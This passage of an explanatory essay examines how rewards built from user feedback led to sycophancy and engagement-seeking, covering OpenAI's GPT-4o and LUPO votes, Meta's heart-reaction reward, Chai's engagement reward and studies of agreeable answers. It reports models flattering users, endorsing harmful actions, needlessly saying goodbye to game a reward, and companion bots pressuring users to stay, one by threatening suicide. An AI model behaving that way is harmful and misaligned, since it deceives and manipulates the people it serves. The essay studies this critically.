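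Users also exposed the fault. Within two days, OpenAI had learned from their complaints about a problem that its tests had not revealed. A complaint can give a reason ("it calls everything I write brilliant"), whereas a thumbs-down from the same person would have added only a low rating to the data, which OpenAI's A/B tests would have averaged with everyone else's.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results look good. It also planned a trial phase in which volunteers could comment on a model before launch. These steps give user metrics less weight in release decisions, but they don't remove user ratings from training.

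### LUPO and the "code red"

GPT-4o's training also used a user signal other than thumbs ratings, and it may have been more important. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), published in the Wall Street Journal in December 2025 and also in Mint, describes this signal. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT shows a user two answers and asks which is better. People involved in the training told the reporters that OpenAI distilled these votes into a training signal known internally as LUPO, for "local user preference optimization".

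Votes between two answers fit the Bradley-Terry formula better than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings do. But they don't remove a preference for flattery, and a flattering answer may look even better next to a blunt one.

LUPO seems to have worked very well at what it measured. Early versions of GPT-4o that engineers had trained heavily on user signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning. But when OpenAI placed one anonymously on LM Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers, it did far better than expected. Training on the signals also raised the number of people using ChatGPT each day. One person who worked on the model told Schechner and colleagues that the increase was "like a 'wow' bump" rather than a small statistical effect.

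The votes may have differed from the ability tests because they rewarded charm, or because they captured qualities that a science test misses, such as a quick, well-judged draft of an email, which is closer to what most people want from ChatGPT. Both probably happened, and neither the votes nor the usage figures can separate the two effects. Some staff had warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them in later updates because users liked the results. If they did so in the March version, that would explain why it was already sycophantic before the thumbs signal was added.

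GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. Some users also found it colder. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with people. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

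At the start of December, Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google. In a memo, he told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and said the company should be, for example, at the top of LM Arena. Schechner and colleagues describe this as making more use of a controversial source of training data, which Altman thought the company could now use without its worst effects. Training a model on side-by-side votes and then ranking it by them raises the same difficulty as the April launch test, since popularity is used both to train the model and to evaluate it.

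OpenAI told Schechner and colleagues that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful in later models. A spokeswoman added that the company tries to "carefully balance user feedback with expert review", along with safety systems and extensive testing, so that ChatGPT can be warm without being overly agreeable. This policy is reasonable in outline, but outsiders can't check the balance without knowing the weight given to each signal, or seeing a published measure of sycophancy at different weights. Meta has published measurements of what its assistant gained and lost from a reward based on users' reactions.

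### Whether ratings belong in the reward at all

Some former staff doubted that balance was enough. Ryan Lowe, who had worked on InstructGPT at OpenAI, responded to the company's second account by writing that including thumbs-up data "at all" was risky, because nobody understood all the ways it could go wrong. Emmett Shear, OpenAI's interim chief executive for a few days in 2023, wanted no reward signal from users. He argued that when a model games a mathematics test, its answers are technically correct but don't hold up, and people can find the trick and fix it, whereas a model can game user ratings only by manipulating the users.

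Steven Adler, who had worked on safety and policy research at OpenAI, focused on the company's lack of testing for sycophancy before the release. He welcomed its admission of this and hoped it would now have a test for every goal in its Model Spec. OpenAI could add such tests and still use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the reward.

The case for keeping user ratings is that users are often the first to know when an answer has failed. But a company could use this information without rewarding the model for approval. Staff could read the conversations that got a thumbs-down, find the mistakes and write better examples, so that a person judges each complaint before it affects the model. This would be slower and more expensive, and it would lose some of the scale that makes ratings attractive.

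Adler's proposal is easier to carry out, but a test only finds faults that someone has thought to look for. OpenAI had listed sycophancy as something to avoid and still had no test for it. Lowe worries about faults that nobody has listed, and the April episode gives him some support, because the only people who noticed anything before launch were testers relying on their impressions. The episode doesn't show that a small, well-tested weight on user ratings would do harm. In the invented example, the model with a weight of 0.2 remains candid nine times in ten.

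### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it immediately cut off access to GPT-4o. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* called the resulting user backlash the largest in the company's history. OpenAI restored the older model to paying customers within days. Altman told reporters that the company had "screwed some things up", but said only a very small percentage of users had intense relationships with a model.

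OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). Campaigners disputed what that number meant. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that one petition objected that ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically and that free users couldn't select GPT-4o at all. The share of people who pick an option depends on who can see it and how many clicks it takes, so the figure is at best a rough measure of how many would have preferred GPT-4o.

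A larger petition to keep GPT-4o had 23,930 signatures by October 2026. In late February, about thirty people had held a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, with hundreds of paper cranes. According to QbitAI, they first asked OpenAI to bring the model back, then to release its weights so that others could run it, and finally only to promise not to delete it.

The signatories had different reasons. Some relied on GPT-4o for work, and some autistic users found that it helped them sort out their feelings and put them into words. Others loved it. Fortune (2026) quoted one who wrote that any model can say "I love you", but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it".

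VentureBeat reported the view that the campaign was evidence of the problem, because the model catered to people's preferences so well that they resisted its retirement. This is hard to test, because attachment to a helpful product looks much the same from outside as attachment to one that has made its users dependent. Users' own accounts can't settle the question if months of conversation with the model have shaped their standards. But the argument goes too far if it lets a company dismiss any customer who complains, including one with an ordinary grievance, such as drafting worse letters without GPT-4o.

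OpenAI used the complaints differently from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in its reward. It said that feedback about GPT-4o had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, with changes to personality, better support for creative work, and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Settings let users say what they want, so the company doesn't have to infer it from clicks, and one person's taste for praise no longer changes the default for everyone. But they can't protect someone who asks for warmth and is harmed by it. OpenAI did not say whether the complaints, or ratings from the users who made them, also entered the reward.

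Software developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's paid API after February. OpenAI scheduled the first version to end on 23 October 2026 and the two remaining text versions to end on 14 January 2027.

### The lawsuits

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before taking his own life, sued OpenAI for wrongful death. Seven more suits followed in November. The Associated Press reported that the plaintiffs alleged OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filings. By December 2026, there were 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

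State governments have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight others in October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states suing in October mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. They also cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users, raise engagement and build dependency.

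These are allegations, and the April update explains only a small part of them. Raine began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, before the update, and the November suits concern GPT-4o in general. We also can't tell from the known cases how often the model caused a crisis. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. But ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and some would have fallen ill anyway. OpenAI maintains that AI's causal role is still unsettled.

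The claim about intent needs different evidence. By OpenAI's accounts, it overvalued a popular signal and misjudged the result, which is different from designing a product to make people dependent. But staff had warned about the signals, and the company returned to them when growth slowed. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, had raised concerns about vulnerable users as early as 2020. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

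## Meta AI: heart reactions as a reward

OpenAI has not published the weight it gave to users' ratings, but Meta has done so for an experiment on its assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of the Meta AI chatbot that differed only in how strongly training rewarded heart reactions, then randomly assigned users to them. The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version with none, but it also began to end conversations for no reason.

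### Users instead of annotators

Han and colleagues object that annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, so a reward built on the annotators' judgements reflects what researchers think users want. They argue that this approach fails once an assistant serves a very large public, whose goals and values differ from the annotators'. For example, an annotator might grade a condolence message on accuracy and completeness, when the person who asked for it cared mostly about whether it sounded like her.

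Han and colleagues call the heart reaction a practical proxy for satisfaction. They wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. They acknowledge that the choice of signal "often begins with 'vibes'" and is checked later.

Meta AI users give a heart by pressing and holding a message and picking the emoji. About 0.1% of the assistant's messages receive one. Hearts are most common in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to end a conversation warmly.

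To check for long-term satisfaction, the researchers used retention, meaning whether a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. A ten-percentage-point higher share of first-day messages with a heart went with 8% higher odds of staying. For the same difference in thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-down they were 7% lower. Odds are the chance of staying divided by the chance of leaving, so if the baseline is 30% of users staying, 8% higher odds corresponds to 31.6%. Hearts had the strongest positive link to retention, and the researchers chose them as the reward.

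### A model that predicts hearts

Because hearts are unpaired, the researchers trained a classifier, called P[Love], instead of a Bradley-Terry model. It takes as input up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message and the assistant's reply, and estimates the probability that the reply will get a heart. Of the million training examples, 100,000 had hearts, a hundred times the natural share.

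Han and colleagues also tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained on single answers instead of pairs. They took a public dataset of annotators' comparisons, removed one answer from each pair and labelled the other good or bad. A model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate at ranking answers. But annotators had judged every answer in that dataset, whereas 999 in 1,000 Meta AI messages get no heart, and P[Love] treats each of those as a negative example. The test therefore gives little evidence of how well a reward model can learn when users don't rate most messages.

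Given one reply that received a heart and one that didn't, P[Love] scores the first higher 85% of the time. Some of this accuracy may come from the user's message, because a person who has just written "thank you so much" is more likely to send a heart whatever the assistant writes next. Han and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell which part of a conversation led to the feedback. They also found P[Love] poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers, and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

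The P[Love] score predicted hearts in live use very well. The researchers took ten earlier versions of the chatbot, averaged each one's score over the same 10,000 prompts, and compared these averages with the changes in the rate of heart reactions recorded in A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95. Even with only ten data points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99. Meta could use such a score to stop a release that users would like less, to the extent that hearts measure what users like.

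None of those ten versions had trained directly on P[Love], and a score that predicts well can stop doing so once a model is trained to raise it. P[Love] still correctly predicted that hearts would increase in the two versions trained on it. Its average rose by 18% in one and 33% in the other, and live hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%, respectively.

### Three rewards and three weights

Two other reward models, both fitted to annotators' comparisons, scored helpfulness and safety. Each of the three reward models had its own prompts: instructions and reasoning problems for helpfulness, attempts to provoke harmful answers for safety, and messages from real users for P[Love]. The chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt, and training moved it towards the highest-scoring one, with a KL penalty to limit the drift. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, and only the weight on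 hearts changed.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in live heart rate | n/a | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongly refused requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The gains are small in absolute terms. Per million prompts, the baseline received about 1,000 hearts, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. The 95% interval for the moderate version's gain is 7 to 187 extra hearts, which barely excludes zero. The calculation also treats every prompt as independent, although one user can give many hearts, so the real uncertainty is wider. The aggressive version's gain is much more certain, with an interval of 187 to 374.

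Han and colleagues put the loss of helpfulness at 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one, but the gaps in score from the baseline are more informative, because the zero of a Bradley-Terry score is arbitrary. A gap of 0.07 means that annotators would pick the baseline's answer over the moderate version's about 52% of the time, and a gap of 0.25 corresponds to about 56% for the aggressive version.

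The moderate version's small drop in measured helpfulness may not be a loss for users, because the study measures helpfulness by predicting what annotators would say, and its own premise is that annotators don't represent users. If that premise is right, some of the lost helpfulness may be a quality that users never wanted. If it is wrong, the moderate version got more hearts but gave slightly worse answers. A survey of users, or a record of whether they finished what they came to do, could have helped show which is true, but the study reports neither.

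P[Love] also gave refusals low scores, even when refusing was right, because people rarely send a heart to an assistant that has just turned them down. The researchers tried to filter such cases out of the training data with a safety classifier, but this barely helped, so they left them in and relied on the safety reward to compensate. This only partly worked, since both heart-trained versions broke safety rules more often than the baseline. Tripling the weight on hearts did not raise the violation rate further.

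### Why the model learned to say goodbye

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. This is probably because satisfied users thank the assistant, it says goodbye, and they add a heart before leaving. Their satisfaction would explain both the farewell and the heart. But P[Love] only predicts hearts, so it gives farewells high scores. Training the assistant to increase those scores then produced farewells in conversations where the user was neither satisfied nor leaving.

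The aggressive version did this most visibly. When one user typed gibberish, it replied with "Bye!" and good wishes, turn after turn. Han and colleagues report no visible reward hacking in the moderate version, but in one of their printed comparisons with the baseline, it answers a greeting by saying how nice it was to chat. Both heart-trained versions ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline.

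Two features of the training made this easy. The reward covered one reply at a time, so the model lost no reward by cutting a conversation short, even if the user would have given a heart three turns later. The helpfulness model also scored answers to a different set of prompts, so it could not penalize needless farewells on the prompts where P[Love] rewarded them.

Goodbyes account for little of the 28% gain in hearts, however. The share of messages with "bye" rose by about two percentage points, and if each of these extra messages earned hearts at twice the usual rate, total hearts would rise by only about 2%. Most of the gain must have come from something else, and the best candidate is tone. Length hardly changed, but the replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Excess cheerfulness is harder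 to measure than extra goodbyes because it is hard to say how much is too much.

As a fix, Han and colleagues propose optimizing for hearts only among answers that already score high on helpfulness. A farewell would pass the helpfulness test if the user had written "that's all, thanks", and P[Love] could then favour it, but it would fail if she had written "hello". This makes helpfulness a minimum requirement instead of one term in a weighted mixture. Skalse and Abate proved that no weighted combination of rewards can express this kind of goal. However, the method stops only what the helpfulness model can detect, so flattery that annotators also like would pass.

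### Who presses the heart

The goodbyes reflect a flaw in P[Love] that a better model might remove. The hearts themselves are also flawed, because only some satisfied users send one, and the kind of answer they get affects how many do. Suppose a million people get a candid answer and another million get a flattering one. The candid answer satisfies 60% of its readers and the flattering answer 50%. But only 0.1% of the satisfied people in the first group send a heart, compared with 0.3% in the second, because people who have just received a compliment are more inclined to return one. The candid answer therefore gets 600 hearts and the flattering answer 1,500.

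The candid answer gets 600 hearts. The flattering one gets 1,500, or 2.5 times as many, although it satisfied 100,000 fewer people. A reward model that predicted hearts perfectly would score the two answers at 0.06% and 0.15%, and more data would only make those estimates more precise. A live A/B test would produce the same ranking, since it counts hearts from the same sort of people. The ranking is wrong whenever flattered users react at more than 1.2 times the rate of the others.

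Surveying a random sample of users would work far better. If the company surveyed 1,000 users from each group and all of them answered, it could expect about 600 satisfied users in one and 500 in the other, a gap more than four times its standard error. Those 2,000 answers would be enough to identify the more satisfied group, while comparing hearts from two million conversations gives the wrong result. In practice, many people ignore surveys too, so the company would have to work to get replies from those who normally stay silent.

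The study doesn't measure satisfaction among users who didn't react, so nobody outside Meta can tell how large this bias is for Meta AI. The concentration of hearts in emotional conversations suggests it could be large. Someone who gets a correct answer about a tax form may be as satisfied as someone comforted after a bad day, but not think to send a heart.

### What the check against retention proves

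The study's evidence that hearts reflect something lasting was their correlation with retention. But users chose whether to send hearts, and a person who already enjoys talking to chatbots is more likely both to send them and to come back. The researchers adjusted for how many prompts a user sent on the first day and how often the user generated images, which removes some of this difference but not differences in temperament. So a chatbot that receives more hearts won't necessarily keep more users.

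The 8% figure is for a rise of ten percentage points in a user's share of hearts. The aggressive version produced a rise about 350 times smaller, from 0.1% to 0.128%. Even if hearts did cause people to stay, the same formula would predict that a rise this small increases the odds of staying by about 0.02%. The A/B test assigned users to versions at random, so it could have measured the effect on retention directly, but Han and colleagues don't include retention in the results they list for the three versions. They mention it as a signal to explore later, and warn that such long-term outcomes are much harder to model from individual replies.

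A better experiment might show that chatbots trained on heart reactions do bring people back. That would establish what users choose, but not whether the choice is good for them.

### Decision utility and experienced utility

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes two meanings of "utility" that economists had conflated. Decision utility is the weight an outcome carries in a person's choices. The utilities in the flats example are decision utilities. Experienced utility is how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome is to live through, which is what Jeremy Bentham meant by "utility" in the eighteenth century.

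In their example, a man with severe amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the two and often uses the bad one. His choices give both toasters the same decision utility, though his experiences with them are very different.

Ordinary memory misleads people in a milder way. In a Toronto hospital, patients undergoing a colonoscopy rated their discomfort every minute and later judged the procedure as a whole. The later judgement had a correlation of 0.67 with the average of their discomfort at the worst moment and in the final moments, but only 0.03 with the length of the procedure, which varied a great deal. In a second experiment with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute in a randomly chosen half. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many patients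 it hurt less than what came before, and this group remembered the procedure as less bad than the other group did.

Kahneman and colleagues call this retrospective judgement remembered utility, and a heart at the end of a conversation seems to be an example. These experiments didn't test chats, but if chats follow the same rule as medical procedures, a warm last message could make a user remember twenty wasted minutes more favourably. Her heart would then accurately reflect a mistaken memory. If she also relies on that memory to decide whether to come back, retention data would contain the same error and so wouldn't reveal it.

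Experienced utility is also only part of what is good for a person. Kahneman and colleagues apply it only where a separate value judgement has already made pleasure and pain the relevant standard. A frank review of a job application is unpleasant to read but may still be very useful to the applicant.

### Longer sessions that are worth less

People with perfect memories can also choose badly. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host refills it because the guest evidently likes chips. That would be fine if the bowl held salad, but the guest is hoping that someone will take the chips away.

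Their model splits the user in two. A thoughtful self decides whether to open the app. Each item she consumes there is worth v to her until she has had enough, and costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item she still wants more with probability q. But an impulsive self also acts, and with probability p it moves straight on to the next item before the thoughtful self can intervene. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. The expected results are

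session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In each line the first term is the part of the session that she wants and the second is the part that she doesn't. With v at 2 and W at 1, the formulas give these results:

| Still wants more (q) | Moreishness (p) | Session length | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
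| 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The last two rows have the same session length. In one the user gains nothing from her visit, and in the other she gains twice as much as in the first row. A company that measures only session length can't tell them apart, even if it sincerely wants to make its users happy. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only moreishness, the content with the longest sessions leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero. As the platform made its content more moreish, the company would see engagement climb steadily until the content passed that point and she deleted the app.

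In this model, retention is a better measure of benefit to the user than session length, because the thoughtful self decides whether to visit. A user who comes back expects the visit to be worth at least as much as the alternatives. This is the best argument for Meta's check, and for OpenAI's claim that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful. But the user in the fourth row also comes back, and she gets no benefit. The model also assumes that the user forecasts her own behaviour correctly and that using the product doesn't change what she wants. Kleinberg and colleagues leave habit formation to later work, but it may be the main concern with a chatbot that acts as a friend.

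In the model, maximising session length can still come close to maximising utility if nothing on a platform is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. To look for evidence of whether this is true of its platform, a company can ask users how they feel after long and short sessions, check whether longer sessions coincide with fewer visitors, or insert a pause and see how many people leave.

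### Chai and the reward for continuing

Before Meta's study, the chatbot company Chai Research had rewarded engagement directly. On its app, people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained a reward model on the app's conversations to predict whether the user would keep talking. At each turn the chatbot generated four replies, and the app showed the one with the highest score. This selection lengthened conversations by up to 70%, with no change to the chatbot itself.

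They then compared three reward models over thirty days on separate groups of new users. One predicted that the conversation would continue, another that the user wouldn't ask for a replacement reply, and the third that both would be true.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| No replacement requested | +3.6% | +24.7% |
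| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward that lengthened conversations the most also improved retention the least. One explanation, from Kleinberg and colleagues' model, is that users found some of the extra conversation hard to stop but didn't value it afterwards. A simpler one is that users replace replies when they are bad, and people leave products that keep giving them bad replies. On either explanation, conversation length was a poor guide even to the company's commercial goal. Irvine and colleagues assume that longer conversations and return visits mean people are enjoying themselves, but their experiments didn't measure well-being.

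Meta now openly pursues engagement in a different product, the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the eight versions released after the launch raised engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users interacted with them.

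The team tried models that predicted hearts, thumbs and whether the user would reply within ten minutes, but found these signals noisy even after heavy filtering. For this product, Meta therefore went back to annotators' comparisons as the main reward, asking them to rank responses by how engaging they were. It kept only the predictions of replies and thumbs-up, which it used to help select training examples. Annotators' judgements didn't prevent over-optimisation either. The reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor on 70.7% of user prompts, an unusually high figure, and usage then fell by 2.9%. The team has since treated any figure over 65% as a warning.

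A reward for continuing the conversation has the opposite bias to a reward for hearts, because it penalises every goodbye, even a timely one. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of young adults' romantic experiences with AI companions, describes characters that invented quarrels and jealousies and begged users to stay. One threatened suicide if the user ended the relationship. The study attributes this behaviour to products being designed to retain users, but it can't show whether the behaviour came from training on engagement, written instructions or imitation of melodramatic fiction.

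### Engagement and well-being

Two randomised trials with a total of 3,534 British adults are the closest test of what such products do to people. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a language model's internal activations to increase or decrease its relationship-seeking behaviour, such as humour, displays of emotion and personal disclosures. In the main trial, 2,028 people talked to one of five versions of the model every weekday for four weeks.

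At first the relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. Meanwhile attachment grew, and people who had talked to these versions were sadder when the weekly conversations ended and more interested in having an AI companion in future. Compared with people who had talked to the colder versions, they did not find the AI more helpful, and their emotional and social health was no better after a month. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking". About 23% of participants showed the pattern individually, wanting the AI more while liking it less.

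These results matter for interpreting hearts and week-long A/B tests. A rating from the first few days overstates how much people will like a warm chatbot later, and a return visit may reflect attachment more than benefit. Moderately warm versions were also more popular than very warm ones in the trial, so more warmth doesn't necessarily make a chatbot more popular. The trial found no harm to well-being from warmth itself, but participants talked for five to ten minutes on a fixed schedule, so we can't tell from it what happens when people are free to talk for hours.

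Studies of freer use suggest harm, but they leave the cause uncertain. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship use predicted lower well-being, apparently because those users spent less time with other people. In the month-long ChatGPT study, described in full in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the heaviest users also fared worst, but the researchers had assigned people only to a type of chatbot, not to an amount of use. People randomly assigned a chatbot with an emotionally expressive voice used it for longer than people assigned a text chatbot, 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4, but they were less lonely and less dependent for the same amount of use.

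Other trials found no harm or some benefit. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people who talked to a companion chatbot daily for three weeks ended up no lonelier than people who played word games, and in the first two weeks they reported a stronger desire to connect with others. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested Flourish, an app built to improve well-being, on university students over a semester. Students given the app maintained their positive moods better than the control group, and their loneliness fell faster.

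A high retention rate could therefore come from a product like Flourish or from one that people want more but like less. Meta's three-way test had already assigned users to versions at random, which was the difficult part. Meta would have learned more about heart reactions by following the same users for a few months and asking a random sample of them how they were than it did from the correlation with retention.

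## Why agreeable answers score higher: studies of people and reward models

People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, and a reward model fitted to their choices usually scores such answers higher. In most datasets this preference is modest, and some of it is justified because users are often right. Training can still turn it into a strong tendency to agree.

### Annotators' choices

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic looked for a preference for agreeable answers in annotators' comparisons that the company had already published. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs, and then predicted the annotators' choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also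 helped, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

They also used 266 common misconceptions to test whether the reward model behind Claude 2 scored agreement above truth. An answer that agreed with the misconception scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time, partly because the bare correction gave no reasons and the model favored explanations. A correction that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. These tests were demanding because each agreeing answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

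Crowd-workers usually preferred the explained corrections too, though less reliably on harder misconceptions. They had no internet access and were not the people who held the mistaken beliefs. Their choices show how well outsiders recognise a persuasive falsehood, but not how people react to being told they are wrong.

### Advice about the user's own conduct

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied that reaction in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in Science. They first measured how often 11 leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed 39% of the actions, and the models' endorsement rate was 48% higher. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had agreed that the poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.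 On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as lying or copying a supervisor's signature onto a document, the models endorsed 47%.

Overall, Cheng and colleagues report that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This appears to mean 49 percentage points, because it is the average of the three figures and the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero by construction.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, people imagined being in a dispute where Reddit readers had blamed the poster, and read a reply that endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. The table shows how much the sycophantic version changed their answers, in points on a seven-point scale.

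| | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic versions more and often described them as "objective" or "fair". In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsement.

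The live chats come closest to user feedback, because people rated replies about their own behaviour. The difference of 0.46 in rated quality is about a third of the standard deviation between participants, as implied by the study's confidence interval. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random participant from the sycophantic group would give a higher rating than one from the other group about 59% of the time. Under a Bradley-Terry model, that corresponds to a reward gap of roughly 0.36.

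The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and left out neutral replies, because readers often took those as endorsement. So the results don't show that people prefer flattery to a careful answer that considers both sides. The participants' own conflicts also had no Reddit verdict, so some people who felt more in the right after the chat may have been correct.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a similar pattern in ratings from a deployed assistant. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower users, for example by distorting their beliefs, received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. This comparison doesn't show whether the difference came from the assistant's behaviour, the subject of the conversation or the kind of person having it.

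### When agreement is deserved

Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. To separate the two, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model grade both the user's claim and how far each answer supported it. They applied this to three datasets: HH-RLHF, the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues had used; Chatbot Arena (now LM Arena), which contains votes from real users; and Community Alignment, which contains judgements by annotators in five countries. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

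| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter. They add that rewarding agreement when it is deserved could still teach a model to agree in other cases too.

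The Chatbot Arena results are less reassuring for companies that train on user feedback. The voters were real users, and they favoured agreement most when the moral claim was invalid. Their preference for agreement also rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones. Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment differ in their questions and answers as well as their raters, so the contrast between their results may have several causes.

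People like answers partly for their tone. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice. The preferred ones contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. Someone describing a bereavement may reasonably want sympathy before advice, and a reward that did not account for this would produce a worse assistant.

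A model can be warm without endorsing the user. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied warmth and endorsement separately and found that a warm, human-like style had no significant effect on whether participants felt in the right or wanted to make amends. A company could therefore keep the warmth and remove the undeserved approval. However, it may be hard to train for warmth without also increasing approval. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite earlier work in which training models to be warm made them less accurate and more sycophantic.

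### How training enlarges a small lead

The earlier rule for the best policy under a KL penalty, new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β), also covers answers that start out unequally likely. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time and corrects her otherwise, and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 more than every correction. Let s be the share of agreement after training. Each increase in s brings in the same extra reward, but the penalty grows faster the further s moves from 0.3. The best s is where the two balance:

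ln(s/(1 − s)) = ln(0.3/0.7) + 0.5/β.

With β at 0.25, the last term is 2, which multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(2), or 7.4. The odds rise from 0.43 to 3.17, and the share of agreement rises from 30% to 76%. The share would rise to only 41% with β at 1, and to 98% with β at 0.1.

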